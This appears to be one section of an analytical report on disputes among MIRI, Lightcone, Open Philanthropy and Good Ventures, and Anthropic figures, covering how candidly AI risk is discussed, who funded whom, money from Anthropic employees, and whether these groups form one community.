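Alexander and Bensinger both relied on quotations they had chosen themselves. The settings in which people made those remarks explain much of the disagreement.

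| Speaker | Statement | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A 50 percent chance of doom | Personal blog |
| Amodei | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Interview on stage, when asked |
| Amodei | Humanity "needs to wake up" | His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| Amodei | Long-term risks are "abstract and distant", so policy should approach them through nearer ones | Statement to lawmakers |
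| MacAskill | The risk of AI takeover is "enormously important" | Review on X |
| MacAskill | The situation is crazy, and the option to slow down would be extremely valuable | Forum reply to Bensinger |

Alexander was right that these people had not hidden their fears. Bensinger's better argument was that Anthropic should be judged by its average statement, with each one weighted by how prominently the company displayed it. By that standard, a number given in answer to a question counts for little, and Anthropic had no urgent warning on its front page. Nobody in the exchange measured this average, although a researcher could do so by coding a sample of the company's announcements, testimony and interviews.

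Amodei's 25 percent is also less informative than it sounds. Shlegeris believed that Amodei put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 percent, and Alexander thought much of Amodei's worry was about permanent dictatorship. If they were right, the figure does not show that Amodei shares MIRI's main fear, though a listener could easily have assumed that he did. But if Amodei really believes the risk of takeover is low, his mild tone about it is honest, and MIRI's quarrel with him would mostly be about whether he is right.

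The statement to lawmakers is Bensinger's strongest example. He thought Amodei could not honestly call such risks distant while expecting very powerful AI within a few years. But Bensinger gave no date for the remark, and calling the risks distant would be far more misleading in 2026 than a few years earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, made a related criticism of Amodei's essay. He thought it implied that Anthropic could handle the danger if it had a small lead over its competitors, and he expected that many of the company's own safety staff disagreed. He also thought people skimming the essay might not realize that Amodei was discussing the possible deaths of most of humanity. Greenblatt works outside MIRI, which suggests that the complaint about Anthropic's tone reflects more than MIRI's old grievances.

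The effect of plain speaking on outsiders is uncertain. Alexander often met people who had been put off by MIRI and took AI risk seriously only after reading him. MacAskill described a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but had dismissed the field as a campaign to stop AI. He guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a large part of the reason. People put off by MIRI are more likely to tell Alexander and MacAskill than MIRI, so these stories cannot show how many others MIRI's blunt message persuaded. Shlegeris doubted that MIRI had made Amodei's task harder, because most of Amodei's audience had never heard of it.

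Someone who briefs European policymakers thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. This person roughly estimated that 2 percent of the officials they dealt with knew enough about the danger to have an opinion, another 10 percent had mostly heard it dismissed, and the remaining 88 percent had never discussed it.

### Whether MIRI helped start the race

Alexander's most hostile argument was that MIRI had caused the whole situation. He said it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and spread excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. Investors had heard that AI would be immensely powerful and paid less attention to the warning that it would destroy the world.

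Mowshowitz, who admired the book, had made a similar point in his *Book Review*. He thought some people had heard MIRI's warning and concluded that superintelligence was exciting and that they should build it first. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares admit their earlier efforts often went badly by their own standards. He also mentioned that Ben Hoffman, the blogger who had criticized the OpenAI grant, called the book *Torment Nexus II*, after a joke about a company that proudly builds the invention a novelist had warned against.

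Bensinger called the story a myth that people repeat because it is funny and suits Altman. He doubted that MIRI had brought advanced AI closer on balance, and thought any such effect was small. He said the fear of accidentally speeding up AI had constrained everything he wrote in 13 years at MIRI. That is good evidence of MIRI's intentions but weak evidence of its effects, since investors could have drawn their own conclusions from even a careful warning.

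Critics of Alexander's argument also pointed out that MIRI was not the only source of excitement. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much wider public, and one commenter didn't think MIRI had planned the 2015 Puerto Rico conference. The commenter added that Anthropic and other supposedly strategic communicators were now creating plenty of excitement, so better strategy might not have prevented the problem.

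To establish how much MIRI mattered, someone would have to show that DeepMind or OpenAI would have started much later, or grown more slowly, without it. Both had other ways to find talent and money. Moskovitz defended the OpenAI grant with a similar argument, that the company would have gone to investors anyway. Anyone who accepts that defence for Open Philanthropy should be slow to blame MIRI for an introduction. But Bensinger can't easily rely on it either, because he had argued in his original post that it was hard to excuse effective altruists by saying somebody else would have done the same, given their unusual combination of traits and views. MIRI was even more unusual in the early 2000s, when very few people were writing about superintelligence.

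## What the disputes share and where they differ

MIRI and Lightcone did most of the criticizing in these disputes, except in the oldest one, where the funder criticized MIRI. The last column of the table lists changes that followed the criticism, whether or not the criticism caused them.

| Years | Subject | Who was funding whom | Cost to the critic | Who changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | MIRI's merits | GiveWell refused MIRI in 2012; Open Philanthropy funded it from 2016 | None, since the critic was the funder | Karnofsky dropped part of his case; MIRI ran itself better |
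| 2017–2026 | The OpenAI grant and work with AI companies | Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and MIRI | None visible; MIRI kept its doubts mostly private until 2026 | 80,000 Hours cut its OpenAI listings; MIRI turned to seeking a halt |
| 2021 | Date of transformative AI | MIRI was near the end of an Open Philanthropy grant | No further grant, for unknown reasons | Cotra moved her median to 2040 |
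| 2021 | Chance of catastrophe | The same grant | None, since Open Philanthropy had asked for the review | Carlsmith went from 5 to over 10 percent |
| 2024 | Good Ventures' exclusions | Lightcone was using up its last Open Philanthropy grant | Little, since renewal was already ruled out | Good Ventures reopened some areas, but apparently not Lightcone's |
| 2024–2025 | Caution among grantees | The same | Little, for the same reason | Muehlhauser confirmed one limit, which Good Ventures later loosened |
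| 2025 | Whether forecasts steered grants | Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI dated from 2020 | None visible | Karnofsky accepted that his dates might count as bad |
| 2025–2026 | Candour and Anthropic | Moskovitz had probably just given MIRI $10 million | None visible | MacAskill, Bensinger and Alexander each took something back |

Outsiders can't tell whether any grant in the table was lost because of something the critic said. The closest a funder came to conceding was Good Ventures' decision to support work on digital minds, which Habryka had argued for. Otherwise, people mostly conceded points about their forecasts, wording and descriptions of one another.

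### Facts, strategy and money

Two disputes were mainly about facts: when transformative AI would arrive, and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. A group that defers to its funder would tend to adopt the funder's numbers, and MIRI plainly didn't, which suggests some intellectual independence. But the numbers don't divide people by community. Alexander's forecast in 2022 was close to Cotra's, and the outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals from far below 1 percent to 77 percent. Disagreement over forecasts is also limited evidence of independence, because an organization can disagree with its funder about 2050 and still do what the funder wants this year.

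The arguments over AI companies and candour were about strategy, where people's actions can be compared with their words. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI turned from technical research to raising the alarm around 2022, about when its last Open Philanthropy grant ran out. MIRI therefore built its campaign for a halt without that funder's support, while Karnofsky and Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, went to work for Anthropic. This is better evidence of independent judgement than any forecast. MIRI's near silence about the OpenAI grant in 2017 weakens that evidence, since it suggests MIRI may have been thinking independently for years before it spoke independently.

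The other disputes were largely about grants: whether MIRI deserved them, what Good Ventures excluded, how the exclusions affected other grantees, and whether forecasts had determined who received funding. A complaint about grants mainly shows that the money mattered to the critic. Whether the critic is financially independent can become clear only later, when they either manage without the money or don't.

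None of the eight disputes tested institutional independence, because nobody was arguing about who should run MIRI or Lightcone. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board along with its grant, but its published reasons for funding MIRI and its 2023 announcement of support for Lightcone mention no such arrangement.

### Critics with and without a grant

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast in a December 2021 essay, when MIRI's two-year grant had a few months left. At the rate of that grant, offending the funder could have cost MIRI about $3.9 million a year, which makes the essay the clearest case of a grantee speaking out at a risky moment. But the risk depended on MIRI's savings. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), so it could evidently live for years on reserves and earlier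 gifts, which left it freer to criticize a funder.

Habryka argued with Moskovitz after learning that Good Ventures would not renew Lightcone's support. Because he had no renewal to protect, his criticism is weaker evidence of independence, but it is more informative, since he could describe refusals, emails and conversations that a current grantee would probably have kept private. He also had more reason to be angry, so his account needs more checking. In 2023, the year of Lightcone's last Open Philanthropy grant, he had already written a critical memo for a meeting of effective altruist leaders, and he later counted sharing it among his efforts to get the movement to shut down. Both Lightcone and MIRI seem to have criticized the funder's circle more freely in private while they still had its money.

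Bensinger's case complicates this pattern. In April 2026, when MIRI's last grant from Open Philanthropy was six years old, he called the funder's bet on OpenAI a disaster. But that June MIRI announced a $10 million gift from Moskovitz, the man behind Open Philanthropy, made shortly after another donor came forward in January. Bensinger was therefore probably criticizing the funder's record within months of the gift. Moskovitz could still decline to give more, though he could hardly take the money back.

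The gift also followed Yudkowsky's December 2025 post accusing Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its grants. Attacking the funder's staff and their reasoning evidently didn't disqualify MIRI. That fits Habryka's guess that criticizing Open Philanthropy was much safer than criticizing Moskovitz himself, since neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger had focused on Moskovitz. The gift doesn't show that Moskovitz had changed his mind about rationalists. In 2024 he had objected to being responsible for their community, whereas MIRI was now asking for money to warn the public and policymakers about AI.

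### Who pays for MIRI and Lightcone now

MIRI's announcement covers four sources of money:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the December 2025 fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching those gifts | $1.6 million | 10% |

MIRI had asked for $6 million. Its fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser, and the anonymous gift took the total past the target. MIRI would have met its goal without Moskovitz, although nobody outside MIRI knows who the anonymous donor is or what ties that person has. With Moskovitz's $10 million gift, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves. His gift is about two thirds of what MIRI received through Open Philanthropy's four grants combined.

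Lightcone has more customers and fewer donors. Habryka reported in his December 2025 appeal that Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million that year in rent and cost about $3.6 million to run. Gifts covered the shortfall, the rest of Lightcone's work and a deferred interest payment on the campus, which together came to about $3.1 million. Some of the rent may still come indirectly from Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field that holds events there.

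Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed $1,458,355 raised from 69 supporters toward a $2 million goal. The total was just above the minimum Habryka had set for keeping the organization open. The average gift was about $21,000, compared with about $5,000 for MIRI's fundraiser, so losing a few donors would hurt Lightcone more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported both MIRI and Lightcone. SFF offers to match outside donations partly to make its grantees more independent. It offered MIRI $1.6 million on the condition that MIRI raise the same amount elsewhere. Lightcone got a much lower matching rate, 12.5 percent on up to $2.6 million, because of the FTX settlement.

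Both organizations have kept working without Open Philanthropy's grants. This is the best evidence that they are financially independent of it, but weaker evidence that they are independent of the people and funders around it. According to Habryka, about half of SFF's evaluators have historically had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone also received a 2025 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, and Habryka helps manage the Long Term Future Fund, another effective altruist grantmaker.

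Donors outside Open Philanthropy also set limits, so groups that leave it for another funder may face new constraints. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Habryka complained that SFF had become cautious and opinionated. He said it permanently barred applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, including jokes told by fictional characters. He also said it had suddenly stopped making fast "speculation grants" to advocacy organizations, which delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time, so he had a reason to stress SFF's faults.

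In 2024 Moskovitz attributed his influence to the lack of other funders. He limited this to unusual projects, because Open Philanthropy already had other donors for the rest. By that reasoning, he lost some influence over rationalist work as Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and hundreds of small donors funded it, and regained some in 2026 when he became MIRI's largest recent donor.

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced his new platform. Tallinn promised $10 million to its first round if other funders gave another $10 million, and Moskovitz's tentative $5 million would supply half of that. Lightcone charges a 3 percent fee on the grants, which would be up to $150,000 on Moskovitz's share. Good Ventures had refused to fund Lightcone, but Moskovitz was now prepared to pay it for a service. He also keeps full control of where his money goes, and no donor can block another's grant, which would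 spare him much of the responsibility he objected to in 2024.

### Money from Anthropic

Much larger donations may come from the founders and staff of Anthropic, the company that MIRI's staff criticized most harshly in 2026. According to *Fortune*, Anthropic has filed to go public and its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Many employees also hold shares, and Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one. In December 2025 Habryka guessed that if Anthropic went public at about $300 billion, its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2027. He expected only about half to be donated, because giving money away well takes time to organize. Even half would be $2.5 billion in the first year, compared with the $1 billion that Manifund expected Coefficient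 Giving to spend on AI safety in 2026, though the staff may prefer other causes.

The obvious precedent for donations from Anthropic employees is the money from FTX. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives reasons to expect the Anthropic money to be safer. Anthropic sells a real product. A crash of the whole industry would stop future gifts, but nobody would be likely to claw back gifts that employees had already made from shares they earned legitimately.

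For MIRI, the harder problem is whether these donors will like its work. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that organizations whose research is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation will tend to get the money, while those that want Anthropic to stop, such as PauseAI and perhaps MIRI, will get little. This could happen without anyone ordering it, because the donors' separate preferences add up. Habryka made the same argument about Good Ventures, where the preferences are those of one couple. Anthropic's staff are less likely to agree with one another than a couple is, however, and even a small minority who share MIRI's fears could pay its whole budget.

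Money from shares in a company could also affect judgement in ways that are hard to notice. A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic argued that society dislikes extreme conflicts of interest among the powerful because even honourable people tend to rationalize when it is unclear whether a particular action would help. A grantee has a milder conflict of interest than a shareholder, but a grantee who hopes for gifts of Anthropic stock would still gain when the company does well.

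Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and that such gifts had to make up less than half of its funding. Neither MIRI nor Lightcone appears to have published comparable limits. MIRI's June 2026 announcement didn't mention AI company employees. Moskovitz, MIRI's biggest donor that year, has money invested in Anthropic, according to a critic on LessWrong, though his fortune came mainly from Facebook.

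Lightcone has been much more open about wanting to attract this money, at least as an intermediary. In his 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote that Lightcone's "relatively adversarial stance toward the labs" made it a poor fit to distribute all the money, but that he saw nobody else preparing to do the job well. He told Chen he hoped people at AI companies with a lot of equity would use his new platform. Manifund and Lightcone then launched an incubator called Surplus and, on its website, told founders about "vast torrents of philanthropic funding" coming from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation (Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, 2026).

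Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) argues for such a channel. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF four times, expected busy new donors to pick safe, conventional charities, hand their money to cautious grantmakers, or be exploited. He thought a shared platform could help them find small and strange projects instead. He was also one of the platform's evaluators, who together receive 2 percent of the grants made on their recommendations. If the plan works, Lightcone will earn fees on money made at companies whose work its leader considers dangerous. These donors could make the grants more independent of Coefficient Giving, but they could also increase Lightcone's reliance on the AI industry.

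### One community or two

Habryka has argued that it makes no sense to group Lightcone and MIRI with Open Philanthropy and Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety researchers. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, he said the organisations had no shared base of power and that Good Ventures had banned Open Philanthropy from funding Lightcone. He was responding to an essay by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had written that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking".

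Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that Episcopalians have nothing to do with Baptists. The churches argue about doctrine, and one church's main donor may refuse to fund the other, but outsiders see Protestants who know each other and often support the same laws. He called it "the narcissism of small differences". He proposed judging the groups by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He thought most of them united to support AI legislation, research into how models work, and efforts to convince officials of the danger.

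Habryka conceded that a few years earlier it would have been better to treat rationalists and effective altruists as one power base, but he thought much had changed since FTX collapsed. He described groups taking steps to "eradicate the other party". He had spent about 40 percent of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, then given up. Since then he had urged organizations to fire certain people and encouraged others to reconsider their ties to the movement. He also admitted that he tended to gain power when effective altruists did, which suggests that the two factions were not wholly separate.

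Ngo thought "eradicate" was a massive exaggeration, because AI safety groups did not fight one another with lawsuits or attacks in major newspapers, as their opponents outside the field sometimes did. The eight disputes mostly support him. They took place in forum posts, podcasts, blogs and an essay full of imaginary conversations, and several ended with apologies. But refusing to fund an organization can do more damage than insulting it, and Lightcone came close to shutting down. Habryka's account persuaded at least one participant to stop grouping Lightcone with the rest.

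The results of Ngo's other test, shared policies, depend on the organization. Carlsmith and MacAskill both favoured ways to slow AI down, but neither endorsed MIRI's view that only a global halt offers real hope. Ngo agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the field. He did not say the same of MIRI, because its proposals would concentrate a great deal of power.

Moskovitz, on the funders' side, has endorsed a view close to Habryka's. In 2024 he wrote that rationalists should find funders who sincerely shared their ideals, and that their community didn't have to be "inextricably linked" to the rest of effective altruism. But neither man has acted as if the break were complete. Moskovitz became a donor to Habryka's platform, and Habryka named Cotra, Shah and Greenblatt among the people he would love to recruit as evaluators, though none had agreed. All three had disagreed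 publicly with MIRI or worked for the funder Habryka had spent years attacking.

One commenter gave a useful reply to Ngo's comparison by taking it literally. The commenter pointed out that conservative Anglicans and Baptists vote alike on many issues and read some of the same blogs, but their members and donors barely overlap and their churches govern themselves in opposite ways, which makes them separate power bases inside one larger movement. This description fitted MIRI fairly well in December 2025, when about 350 individual donors and SFF were funding its campaign. It fitted less well a few months later, once most of MIRI's new money had come from Moskovitz.
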